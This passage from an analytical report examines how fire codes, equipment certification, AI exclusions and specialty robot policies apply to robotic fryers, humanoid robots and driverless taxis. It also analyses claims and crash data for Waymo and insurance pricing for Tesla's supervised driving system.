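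Insurers had more influence over systems that restaurants already owned. UL doesn't require anyone to replace an old system, but the fire authority, the manufacturer or the insurer may press for it, according to the Fire Equipment Manufacturers' Association's *Restaurant Fire Protection Changes UL Standard 300* (2021). Koorsen (2013), which sells fire protection, claims that most ordinary insurers insist on UL 300 systems and that the specialist insurers who accept restaurants without them charge 30% to 300% more. If that is right, a restaurant with a $10,000 premium would pay at least $3,000 extra a year, and a $3,500 upgrade would pay for itself within about 14 months.

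The French King received all three kinds of pressure. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that the manufacturer recommended replacing dry systems in 2000 and stopped servicing them two years later. The restaurant's first insurer refused to renew its policy in 2002, two years before the state announced that dry systems no longer met the fire code, but the restaurant bought a policy from Interstate and kept its old system. One restaurant can't show how much each group contributed nationally, but it seems likely that UL and the manufacturers determined which systems new kitchens got, fire codes made those systems compulsory, and insurers mainly pushed owners of old kitchens to replace theirs sooner.

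### Did fires or losses fall?

Reported fires in US eating and drinking places fell by 64% between 1980 and 2008, from 23,300 to 8,370. Nearly all of that fall had happened by 2000–2004, when fires averaged 8,520 a year, according to the National Fire Protection Association. We can't tell from these totals whether UL 300 contributed, because they don't include yearly figures from around 1994, when UL 300 took effect, and the national reporting system changed in 1999. The average fell to 7,410 in 2010–2014, but recent counts are above 9,000 again.

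An extinguishing system limits a fire after it starts, so damage per fire is a better measure of UL 300's effect than the number of fires. Average damage fell from about $28,000 per fire in 2004–2008 to $22,000 in 2010–2014 and at most $19,000 in 2017–2021. Adjusting for inflation would make the fall steeper. Better systems gradually replacing old ones could explain the fall, but so could restaurants reporting more small fires. A convincing study would compare similar kitchens with and without UL 300 systems, but there doesn't seem to be one.

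### Which rules already apply to a robot cook?

Rogelberg reports that Flippy can prepare more than 40 fried foods. According to Fast Casual, it works in seven US states for chains including White Castle, Jack in the Box and Wing Zone. Other companies make robotic burger grills and robot arms that serve coffee from kiosks. The ordinary rules apply to all of these machines.

| Area | Main rules | Fryer or grill | Coffee kiosk |
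|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | NFPA 96, with a UL 300 system | Apply | Usually don't apply, because coffee makes no greasy vapour |
| Electrical safety | A recognised laboratory's approval | Apply | Apply |
| Food hygiene | Local food codes, with NSF standards for equipment | Apply | Apply |
| Worker guarding | OSHA rules on guards and on cutting power for repairs | Apply | Apply when employees clean or repair it |

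Miso Robotics' *Meet Flippy Fry Station* lists the current Flippy as certified by NSF, a public-health standards organisation, and tested to UL 763, the standard for motor-driven food-preparation machines in commercial kitchens. Chef Robotics, whose robots assemble meals in food factories, also has an NSF certificate, which covers whether the equipment is safe for food contact and easy to clean (RoboticsTomorrow, *Chef Robotics Announces NSF-Certified Flexible Meal Assembly Robot*). According to Slawsky (2026), in *Crave Robotics achieves certification milestone*, Crave Robotics obtained certificates for its food kiosks from UL Solutions, NSF and the vending industry's trade association within six months.

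Miso also advertises that Flippy complies with US Department of Labor rules and that employees under 18 can operate it, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Miso and Roboworx Team to Deliver Comprehensive Restaurant Automation Solutions* (2025). Federal rules already allow 16- and 17-year-olds to use an ordinary deep fryer, and 14- and 15-year-olds to use one that raises and lowers its baskets automatically. An underwriter shouldn't treat compliance with these rules as a test of Flippy's vision software. The claim in QSRweb's *Flippy* that the robot works while "eliminating workplace injuries" is also doubtful, since employees still have to clean it.

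### What do the certificates leave out?

The fire rules partly make up for the lack of any test of the robot's vision. In the fryer fire described at the start, a UL 300 system should put out oil burning on the fryer whether a cook or a robot spilled it, but it may not reach oil that has run across the floor.

The robot can also interfere with the fire system. Its arm or frame might block a nozzle, and no UL 300 test includes a basket hanging in the way of the spray. NFPA 96 requires a specialist to re-evaluate the extinguishing system before anyone moves or modifies the appliances under it, which should catch a badly placed frame. In Bellevue, Washington, moving or replacing cooking equipment can also require a restaurant to upgrade an old system under the fire code, according to the city's *Non UL 300 Suppression Systems*. Installing a robot may therefore lead some restaurants to replace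 old dry-powder systems.

NFPA 96 requires a kitchen's fire-suppression system to cut the power that produces heat when it goes off, but that doesn't clearly include the power to a robot arm's motors. The arm could keep lowering baskets into a burning fryer. Cutting its power might leave it stuck in front of a nozzle, so it would be better for the arm to move clear before stopping.

Faster cooking can change the cleaning schedule. Miso advertises in its QSRweb listing that Flippy works twice as fast as a human fry cook. If the restaurant sells more fried food as a result, more grease reaches the hood, and a kitchen that needed an inspection every six months may need one every three months.

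A robot can expose diners to allergens even when its arm is clean and the fryer works properly. If it puts a basket of potatoes into the vat used for shrimp, a diner with a shellfish allergy could end up in hospital. NSF's advice to designers of food robots starts with a standard on materials, but the choice of material can't prevent this mistake. Food codes require restaurants to train their employees about allergens, but the manufacturer trains the robot. The simplest solution is to fry the shrimp in a vat that the arm can't reach.

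When a robot works alone, an automatic system can still put out a fire, but no one is there to notice smoke before the detector does or to use a hand-held extinguisher on a fire the nozzles can't reach. Miso advertises "self-healing" software and 99% uptime. An insurer should find out whether "self-healing" allows the robot to restart after a safety stop before anyone has looked at the fryer. Even at 99% uptime, a kitchen open 4,000 hours a year would be without its robot for 40 of them, and someone who rarely fries by hand would have to take over, probably at short notice.

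The certificates on Miso's website also don't identify a software version, so an insurer can't tell which updates came after them.

### Conditions an insurer could set

An insurer could start with conditions that it already uses for human cooks and add a few for the robot.

| Condition | Existing practice or extrapolation? | What the insurer could check |
|---|---|---|
| A UL 300 system with service every six months | Existing practice | The contractor's report |
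| Hood inspection and cleaning under NFPA 96 | Existing practice | Dated reports and photographs |
| Prompt notice of any fault in the fire system | Existing practice | Service records, after a claim |
| A new evaluation of the fire system when the robot arrives | Existing NFPA 96 rule; extrapolation as a robot condition | The installer's signed report |
| Electrical and hygiene certificates for the robot | Existing practice among buyers and regulators; extrapolation for insurers | The laboratory's listing |
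| Power off before cleaning or clearing a jam | Existing workplace rule for hazardous servicing; extrapolation for insurers | A visit at closing time |
| A person present while the oil is hot | Existing practice in some British policies; extrapolation for robots | Staff rotas and the robot's log |
| An arm that moves clear and stops when the fire system goes off | Extrapolation | A demonstration without releasing the liquid |
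| A separate vat for major allergens, beyond the arm's reach | Extrapolation | A photograph or visit |
| No automatic restart after a safety stop | Extrapolation | A test in the kitchen |
| A repeat of relevant tests after updates to sensing or movement | Extrapolation | The manufacturer's results and software version |
| Staff who have practised frying by hand | Extrapolation | Training records |

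The insurer might not need a new form for the later conditions. The standard protective safeguards endorsement has an open category, P-9, where the insurer can describe its own safeguard, such as a sensor that shuts off the burner. But the wording is poorly suited to robots. The exclusion for poor upkeep applies only to equipment "over which you had control", and the other exclusion applies only if the restaurant knew about the fault. If the manufacturer's overnight update disables the sensor and a fire follows, the restaurant can argue that it neither controlled the sensor nor knew it had failed. The restaurant would have a good chance of keeping its cover, and it should, since it could have done little to prevent the fire. But the endorsement would then give nobody a reason to test the update.

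An insurer that wants the update tested could make coverage conditional on a rental contract that requires the manufacturer to test it and report any disabled safeguard. The restaurant can negotiate this requirement before signing, at least if it is a large enough customer. The insurer could also ask for checks during existing maintenance visits. Miso has hired a service company, Roboworx, to help maintain its robots, and a technician who comes to replace a part could record the software version and test the burner cut-off in a few minutes.

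Such a technician would have a reason to write down what was wrong. In the New York Supreme Court case *New York Marine and General vs. NY Firetech Inc* (2024), an insurer sued over a fire at a New York restaurant, and a hood-cleaning contractor argued in its defense that the restaurant had never replied about a fire hazard or booked another cleaning. A robot technician who might face a similar lawsuit would want a dated report showing that the cut-off didn't work and that the restaurant knew. Once the restaurant has that report, it can no longer claim ignorance under the endorsement, so it has a strong reason to tell its insurer and switch the fryer off.

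## What cover do insurers sell for robots now, and what do they refuse?

Instead of writing conditions for a robot, an insurer can exclude AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers asked state regulators for permission to do this in 2026. The paper cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that by April regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Tokio Marine have filed exclusions.

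These figures count permissions, which insurers may never use. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its permission. Andrew Hill, of the broker WTW in London, says AI exclusions are still relatively uncommon (Garlick, *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*). But the filings leave out most "surplus lines" insurers, which take on unusual risks and generally don't need approval for their wording. Nobody seems to have published the share of restaurants whose policies now exclude AI.

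### Would the exclusions apply to the fryer fire?

Many US general liability policies use wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation but not physical injuries such as burns. Another, CG 40 47, also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

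Some insurers wrote broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in a product "incorporating" it. A robotic fryer is such a product, so the diner's lawyer could trigger the exclusion by blaming the vision software, even if the real cause was a greasy hood. But Berkley appears to have designed the wording for directors' and professional liability policies, which rarely pay for burns. The exclusion would matter much more to a restaurant if insurers copied it into general liability policies.

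| Exclusion | What it removes | Would it bar the diner's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance Services Office, CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury from generative AI | No |
| Insurance Services Office, CG 40 47 | The same, plus bodily injury and property damage | Only if the fryer's model counts as generative AI |
| W.R. Berkley | Any claim involving actual or alleged use of AI | Yes, if it were in the restaurant's general liability policy |

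The cook would still get workers' compensation, because state law sets those benefits and an insurer can't remove them with an AI exclusion. The diner and the landlord have less protection. The manufacturer's promise to indemnify the restaurant is also worth less if the manufacturer's own policy has the same exclusion.

### Is a robot's control model generative AI?

The Insurance Services Office defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, such as text, images and code. A model that estimates from a camera image that a basket is 70% full is trained on data, but few people would call its estimate content. An insurer could argue that the estimate is a "response" to the image, but that reading would make almost every learned model generative, so the word would not narrow the exclusion. US courts usually interpret ambiguous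 exclusions against the insurer, so the restaurant would probably win.

Humanoid robots are a harder case. Some use a model that turns camera images and a spoken instruction into a series of joint movements. Developers often build these models on a language model, and some of the models produce movements with the technique image generators use. If the robot dropped a box on a customer, the insurer could reasonably argue that the movement was a response created by the model. The customer's lawyer could reply that a swinging arm is nothing like text or images. The forms are less than a year old, and it is hard to predict which argument a court would prefer.

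The exclusion could also apply to a machine whose arm doesn't use generative AI. Many courts require only a loose causal connection for an injury to "arise out of" something. If a programmer used an AI assistant to write the fryer's conventional speed controller, an insurer might argue that a burn arose out of generative AI. The argument seems a stretch, but AI now writes so much software that insurers could make it about most new machines.

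The broader exclusions leave less room to dispute whether they apply. Reuters' *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025) explains that Berkley and another insurer, Cincinnati, borrowed from the OECD's definition of AI, which is broad enough that even a statistical model might qualify, and the fryer's vision model certainly would. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office also confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions by themselves. Depending on the definition, "agentic" could describe a robot much better than "generative" does.

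### Does refusing cover make anyone safer?

In the earlier sensor example, if the insurer excludes the robot, a restaurant with several million dollars in assets installs the sensor, which it wouldn't do with full cover at a flat premium. A restaurant with $300,000 in assets still doesn't install it, and its victims may now go without most of their compensation.

An exclusion can therefore make a rich business more careful than lax insurance would, but only if the owner knows about it. If it arrives among a dozen other forms at renewal, the owner may not notice it until they file a claim.

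CSIS worries more about lost business, since companies often refuse to deal with a supplier that can't prove it has insurance. It describes insurers as regulating AI "by withdrawal" and cites an October 2025 chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. The chart pairs 14 AI risks with eight kinds of insurance, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded.

Many of the 90 are combinations that nobody would expect an insurer to cover, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy, so the number is less alarming than it looks. The chart is also adapted from 2023 work by the broker Aon, which predates the new exclusions, so it can't show that insurers have withdrawn cover. For robots, the more useful finding is that cover for bodily injury and damage to physical property remains available under general and product liability insurance. Actuarial Post's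 *Insuring physical AI* similarly predicts that traditional policies will cover most robot incidents. A restaurant whose policy has no AI exclusion may not need a special robot policy.

### Robot policies on sale

A special policy is more useful where ordinary insurance has a gap. PYMNTS describes a programme from Axis for companies that make or deploy autonomous robots. It covers injuries and damage when a robot's AI misjudges its surroundings, and physical damage caused by a hacked robot. It also pays for lost production when an update or a sensor failure stops the robot without damaging anything. This would help a restaurant whose fryer stopped working for a month, a loss that ordinary business interruption insurance wouldn't cover. Another insurer, Relm, sells a policy called PONTAAI that includes cover for injury and property damage.

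Tokio Marine & Nichido, a large Japanese insurer, planned to start selling AI robot insurance to businesses in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that the policy pays for repairs, harm to other people and their property, and replacement workers or a rented robot. The premium is about 20% higher than for conventional industrial cover. Late that month, Ziegler's *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein* (2026) described the policy as available.

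A related company, Tokio Marine HCC International, and the broker Adrian Flux announced a UK household policy for humanoids on 29 October. It covers damage to the robot, theft, injuries to other people and emergency recovery after a malfunction, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026). Beinsure also reports that domestic humanoids should reach British homes from 2027, so the policy is on sale before there are many robots to insure. The Tokio Marine group is selling robot insurance in two countries while seeking permission to exclude AI in a third. It may be doing both because an insurer can remove a risk from its general policies in order to charge for it separately.

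China Pacific launched its humanoid policy in September 2025. It covers the robot and harm to others, from testing to commercial use, and customers can buy it by the day, week or month. The Russian news agency Prime reports that another Chinese insurer, Ping An, includes the premium in robot lease payments, but adds that robot insurance is not yet universal even in China.

In Hong Kong, a partnership between Zurich and YAS, an insurance technology company, covers businesses' robot repair costs, according to Life Insurance International. YAS runs a separate protection pool for 100 security robots operated by Axonex. The pool is on top of Zurich's cover and pays for eight kinds of rare, severe failure, including a bad update that disables many robots at once, according to YAS's *Axonex security-robot fleet*.

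| Product | Buyer | What it pays for | Published price | Published safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokio Marine & Nichido | Businesses in Japan | Repairs, harm to others, replacement workers or robots | About 20% above conventional cover | None found |
| Tokio Marine HCC | UK households | Damage, theft, harm to others, recovery after malfunctions | None found | None found |
| Axis | Robot makers and deployers | Injury, damage, hacked robots, lost production | None found | None found |
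| Relm's PONTAAI | Businesses that make or use AI | Injury and damage, among other liabilities | None found | None found |
| China Pacific | Businesses with humanoids | Damage to the robot, harm to others | By the day, week or month, but no amount found | None found |
| Zurich with YAS | Businesses in Hong Kong | Robot repairs | None found | None found |
| YAS pool | Axonex | Eight rare, severe failures | Depends on recorded use | Live data from every robot |

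### Only one published condition

Of the seven sellers, only YAS says publicly that it requires records, and it describes its product as "a protection pool, not a policy". Each robot reports its patrol hours, collisions, navigation faults, sensor health and software version. YAS uses the data to set the price and to warn the operator before something goes wrong. This is close to what an insurer would need to reward careful operators, but YAS has published no evidence that the Axonex robots have had fewer accidents as a result. None of the seven says publicly that it requires a certificate or a test.

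The insurers may well have conditions that they don't advertise. Underwriters often put them in the application form or negotiate them with each customer. In 2023, Tokio Marine & Nichido presented its risk assessment work for delivery robots to a Japanese government meeting alongside its insurance for them, so it was at least thinking about safety before it sold the new policy. But unpublished conditions have less influence. Fire-suppression manufacturers knew what UL 300 required, but a robot manufacturer can't design for a requirement it doesn't know about, and a restaurant can't consider that requirement when choosing a robot.

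The published prices give businesses little reason to take care either. If Tokio Marine & Nichido charged every customer the same extra 20%, a business would save nothing by adding a sensor. The 20% also wouldn't show that AI robots are 20% more dangerous, because it may also pay for the replacement workers or for the insurer's uncertainty. But China Pacific charges by the day, so a business pays more when it uses the robot more. Shavell considered this a benefit even if the insurer can't observe how careful the business is. A premium included in a lease is harder for the business to notice, though the leasing company may prefer robots that are cheaper to insure.

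Insurers mostly promote these policies as a way to get more robots into use. The Tokio Marine & Nichido policy is meant to make it easier for companies to adopt robots (이, 2026, *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*). Zurich's chief executive for Greater China, Eric Hui, spoke of "using insurance to support technological development". Aioi Nissay Dowa developed a plan for self-driving robots in 2023 with their manufacturer, ZMP, after Japanese traffic law changed. The law had treated delivery robots as mopeds, so car insurance covered them during trials. They needed a new kind of policy once the law gave them roughly the same road rules as pedestrians. These aims are legitimate, but an insurer trying to attract the first customers in a new market has little reason to begin with a demanding test.

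Some insurers already do more checking for software. Through aiSure, Munich Re agrees a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI does worse. Its experts examine the model first, and the error rate helps set the price. For a fryer, the insurer could run the vision model on recordings of 10,000 baskets and charge more if it misjudged 50 of them than if it misjudged five. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, another insurer, require a company to answer structured questions about how it governs its AI before they will cover it. These examples suggest that the conditions missing from robot cover aren't missing simply because AI is impossible to examine.

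### Which parts of the risk are uninsurable?

Insurers often judge a new risk with nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Five concern the losses: whether they happen at random, the largest possible loss, the average loss, how often losses occur, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer. Two more are whether customers can afford the premium and whether the policy covers enough. The last two are whether the insurance is consistent with public policy and whether it is legal.

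The Geneva Association applied these criteria to generative AI and found that the worst problems were the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the customer's information advantage. CSIS's paper gives the same three in its main discussion, but its list of key judgments replaces average loss with loss frequency. The Geneva Association, however, expects losses from generative AI to become frequent enough to study in the medium term. It also calls its ratings subjective.

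Robots do better on at least one of the three. CSIS points out that false content from AI has led to anything from a loss of 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline's chatbot, to a claim for $110 million. Robots can also cause losses of very different sizes, but insurers have decades of claims for burns, crushed hands and kitchen fires, and a burn costs about the same to treat whether a robot or a person caused it. The largest possible loss is also easier to estimate for robots, because an insurer can count how many fryers share a model but may not know how many businesses rely on the same chatbot.

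The Geneva Association considers traditional AI, which does a narrow task such as classification, relatively insurable. This group includes a fryer that only estimates how full its baskets are. A humanoid that follows spoken instructions around a hotel is more like generative AI, because the insurer can't list everything someone might ask it to do.

### Few claims and hidden details

Insurers know roughly what a burn costs, but not how often robots will burn people. They don't even have a reliable count of the robots. Beinsure reports that just over 19,100 humanoids were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, while a Chinese industry body, cited by Garlick, counted more than 40,000 deliveries in China alone. If those robots had seriously injured 20 people, the rate would be about one injury per 1,000 robots on the first count and one per 2,000 on the second, so the uncertain robot count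 alone could make an insurer's estimate wrong by a factor of two.

Insurers also know little about how customers use their machines. In 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market and reported that underwriters collected "little data on AI usage". Insurers are partly to blame, because they could ask customers for this information. A robot is also easier to investigate than a chatbot, because an inspector can watch it work.

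If an insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, the careful ones may leave. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose half the restaurants an insurer covers have expected fryer losses of $1,000 a year, and the other half $3,000. The insurer can't tell which is which, so it charges everyone $2,000. If the careful restaurants are willing to pay only $1,500, they cancel, and the insurer has to charge the remaining restaurants $3,000. A $300 test that identified the careful restaurants would let the insurer offer them a $1,300 policy, and they would stay.

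In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses, those that had experienced serious failures with generative AI tended to be more interested in insuring it. This may be adverse selection, but a careful company can also learn from a failure that it needs insurance.

### What one bad update does to the price

Accumulation risk can make insurance expensive even if the average loss is small. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

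Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robotic fryers, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten of them, costing $1 million. It would see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so a reserve of $2 million is almost always enough. But if the 1% is the chance of a bad update that damages every fryer, the insurer owes $100 million in a year when that happens and nothing otherwise. Its average cost is still $1 million a year, but it needs a far larger reserve, and investors expect a return on that money.

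The table assumes that investors want 8% a year and ignores the insurer's other expenses.

| How the losses happen | Average yearly claims | Money the insurer needs | Approximate premium per fryer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $1 million | $2 million | $1,160 |
| One bad update reaches all 1,000 fryers | $1 million | $100 million | $9,000 |
| The manufacturer updates 100 fryers first and stops if they fail | $100,000 | $10 million | $900 |

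A real insurer would pay less than this for its reserves, because the same money can back unrelated risks such as storms and car crashes. The last row also assumes that the fault appears before the manufacturer updates the other 900 fryers. Even so, updating in stages could cut the premium a lot, and an insurer doesn't need to understand the model to check whether a manufacturer does this. None of the sellers in the earlier table publishes a requirement for staged updates.

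An insurer can instead limit what it pays when many robots fail together. The YAS pool does this with caps and waiting periods. All 100 of its robots belong to the same fleet, so one bad update could lead to claims on every one of them.

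## What do self-driving cars show about insuring AI-controlled machines?

Insurers have far more evidence for pricing driverless taxis than for pricing robotic fryers or humanoid robots. Nearly every US state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so insurers have decades of claims from almost the whole driving population. They can measure both human and computer drivers by claims per million miles. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has also required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and it publishes the reports. If insurers can't judge the safety of a driverless taxi, they are unlikely to do better with a fryer.

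### Fewer claims per mile

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo have published two studies comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers. The studies use third-party liability claims, in which other people seek payment for injuries or damage to their property, as a rough measure of the crashes a driver caused.

The first study covered 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. It found no injury claims (Waymo, 2023) and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles. Privately owned cars in the same zip codes had 3.26 property damage claims and 1.11 injury claims per million miles, so human drivers would have had about four injury claims over 3.8 million miles.

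The second study added Los Angeles and Austin and covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. According to Waymo (2024), the human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The researchers also compared Waymo with human drivers in recent car models, because a new car with automatic braking should crash less often whoever drives it. In that comparison, Waymo's property claims were 86% lower instead of 88%, and its injury claims were 90% lower instead of 92%.

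Waymo employees co-wrote both studies, and the company supplied its own claims data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also points out that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the human drivers in the first study drove, and that the estimate may be inaccurate. But the human rate of property damage claims was over four times Waymo's, so those drivers would have to have driven over four times as far as Swiss Re estimated to explain the difference. The small number of claims is a bigger weakness, especially since people can claim for an injury long after a crash.

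### What the crash reports add

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, has less reason to favor Waymo. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with human crashes in the same areas. The records are hard to compare because companies had to report even trivial scrapes to NHTSA, while people report only about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each automated vehicle's crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They decided that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes.

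Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo's cars drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so an insurer can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure.

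Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, nearly five times the distance in a study its researchers published in 2025. According to the page, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The company raises the human rate for all injury crashes because people don't report 32% of them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in all injury crashes would be about 74%.

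| Source | Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 3.8 million miles | Property claims | 3 | 12 | 76% | 30–95% |
| | Injury claims | 0 | 4 | 100% | 14–100% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 25.3 million miles | Property claims | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
| | Injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Crashes worth reporting to police | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–76% |
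| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Some of the counts are approximate because they come from published rates. The ranges were calculated for this report, not taken from the studies. They are based on the counts alone and leave out any uncertainty in the human rate, so the real uncertainty is greater.

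Liability claims fell further than crashes, probably because other drivers cause many of Waymo's remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo vehicles rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, but were hit from behind at a rate only 40% lower. Waymo's liability insurer would usually pay for the first kind of crash and not the second. NHTSA's records don't establish who was at fault, as Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive* notes about 16 Waymo collisions in Austin. An insurer learns who was at fault by handling claims, so its files can be more useful for pricing than the public reports.

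Percentage reductions can mislead an insurer setting a price. Waymo reports that its cars' injury crash rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles. Most of that gap comes from the human rate, which was 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The insurer's costs depend on Waymo's own rates, which were 0.67 and 0.86.

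### What the record leaves out

The results are weak evidence about other companies. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. The IIHS researchers found 50 Cruise crashes that a person would have reported, but had no mileage data to turn that count into a rate. Cruise's driverless programme later closed, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

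Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids the mileage problem by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. The ratio was similar without the company that dominates the data, but its 95% range ran from 0 to 45. This is mildly encouraging about the other companies, but companies with very different crash rates could have the same mix of crashes.

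The same study found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Injuries occurred in 28% of the driverless crashes it compared and 66% of the human ones, and Jang attributes about 42% of that difference to empty cars. Empty cars save insurers money because there is nobody inside to hurt, but that saving isn't evidence of better driving, and it would shrink if Waymo filled more of its seats. This problem affects the Swiss Re studies less, because a driver's own injuries don't normally count as a third-party claim.

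Deaths are too rare for the independent data to show whether self-driving cars cause fewer than human drivers. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would also have had a better than even chance of causing no deaths over that distance. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound for the self-driving cars is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

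Software changes make even the large numbers less useful. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in what the insurer is covering. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, deal with thin data by averaging:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate for all cities

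Z is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the amount of data. The paper uses 648 Waymo crashes, many of them minor, over about 116 million miles, which is an overall rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, but with only 7 million miles its Z was 0.115. The estimate for Austin is therefore 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1. Phoenix had over six times Austin's mileage, but its Z was only 0.455.

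Waymo had no usable record in Miami, and the paper's 95% range for the city runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, so the highest plausible price for insurance would be 250 times the lowest. The central estimate of 0.68 is also far below the rate in all four cities with data, which is a reason to distrust the model. Even an insurer that has covered driverless taxis for years would still have to guess at the price when they arrive in a new city.

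### Paying less when the car drives

Lemonade, a US insurer, charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is on, according to PYMNTS. Despite the system's name, the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over, so the record of Waymo's driverless cars can't justify the discount. IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much.

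Other insurers are more cautious. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a US insurers' association, wants credible data on how often automated cars crash, how badly, why and what repairs cost before insurers price miles driven by automated cars differently. Lemonade may have better data than its competitors, but it may also be pricing low to enter a new market, as Trout would expect.

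The discount gives drivers a reason to use the system more. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year and pays 10 cents a mile for insurance, or 5 cents with the system on. Using it for 6,000 miles cuts the yearly bill from $1,000 to $700, and using it for 9,000 cuts it to $550. The added use makes the roads safer only if a supervised Tesla is safer than the same person driving unaided on the extra roads where the discount persuades them to switch it on.

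Tesla's incentive is weaker. The discount makes its system cheaper to use and so easier to sell, but if every version gets the same 50% discount, Tesla gains nothing extra from it by improving the software. That would change if Lemonade priced each version separately. If a new version reduced expected claims by a fifth and the price fell from 5 cents a mile to 4, a driver who used it for 9,000 miles a year would save another $90. Across a million cars, that is $90 million a year, some of which Tesla could collect by charging more for the software. Car insurers already set different prices for different car models, so pricing by software version would be a small step if they had enough claims data for each version.

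A taxi fleet avoids this problem because the company that pays the premium also controls the design. PYMNTS reports that Allianz Partners will provide both fleet and product liability insurance for Waymo's launches in London and Munich. An insurer that holds both policies gains little from the kind of dispute that followed the fryer fire, and it has a reason to ask how Waymo tests its updates. For the insurance to encourage safer updates, Waymo's premium would still have to depend on how it tests them, and its parent company, Alphabet, could bear most losses without insurance.

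### How much cover, and who pays first?

In the United States, 38 states have rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles. According to PYMNTS, the minimum ranges from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Ordinary drivers in California need only $30,000 of cover for one person's injuries.

A higher minimum for insurance coverage gives the insurer more reason to investigate a car's safety. Suppose a small taxi company buys only the minimum, and better brakes would cut the yearly chance of a $3 million injury by 0.1 percentage points per car. The brakes would save the insurer $750 per car each year in Arkansas and $3,000 in California, so an inspection costing $1,000 per car would be worthwhile only in California. The rules matter much less for Waymo, which has more to lose than either minimum. California also accepts a bond or proof that the company can pay claims itself,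 so a large company can satisfy the rule without an outside insurer examining its cars.

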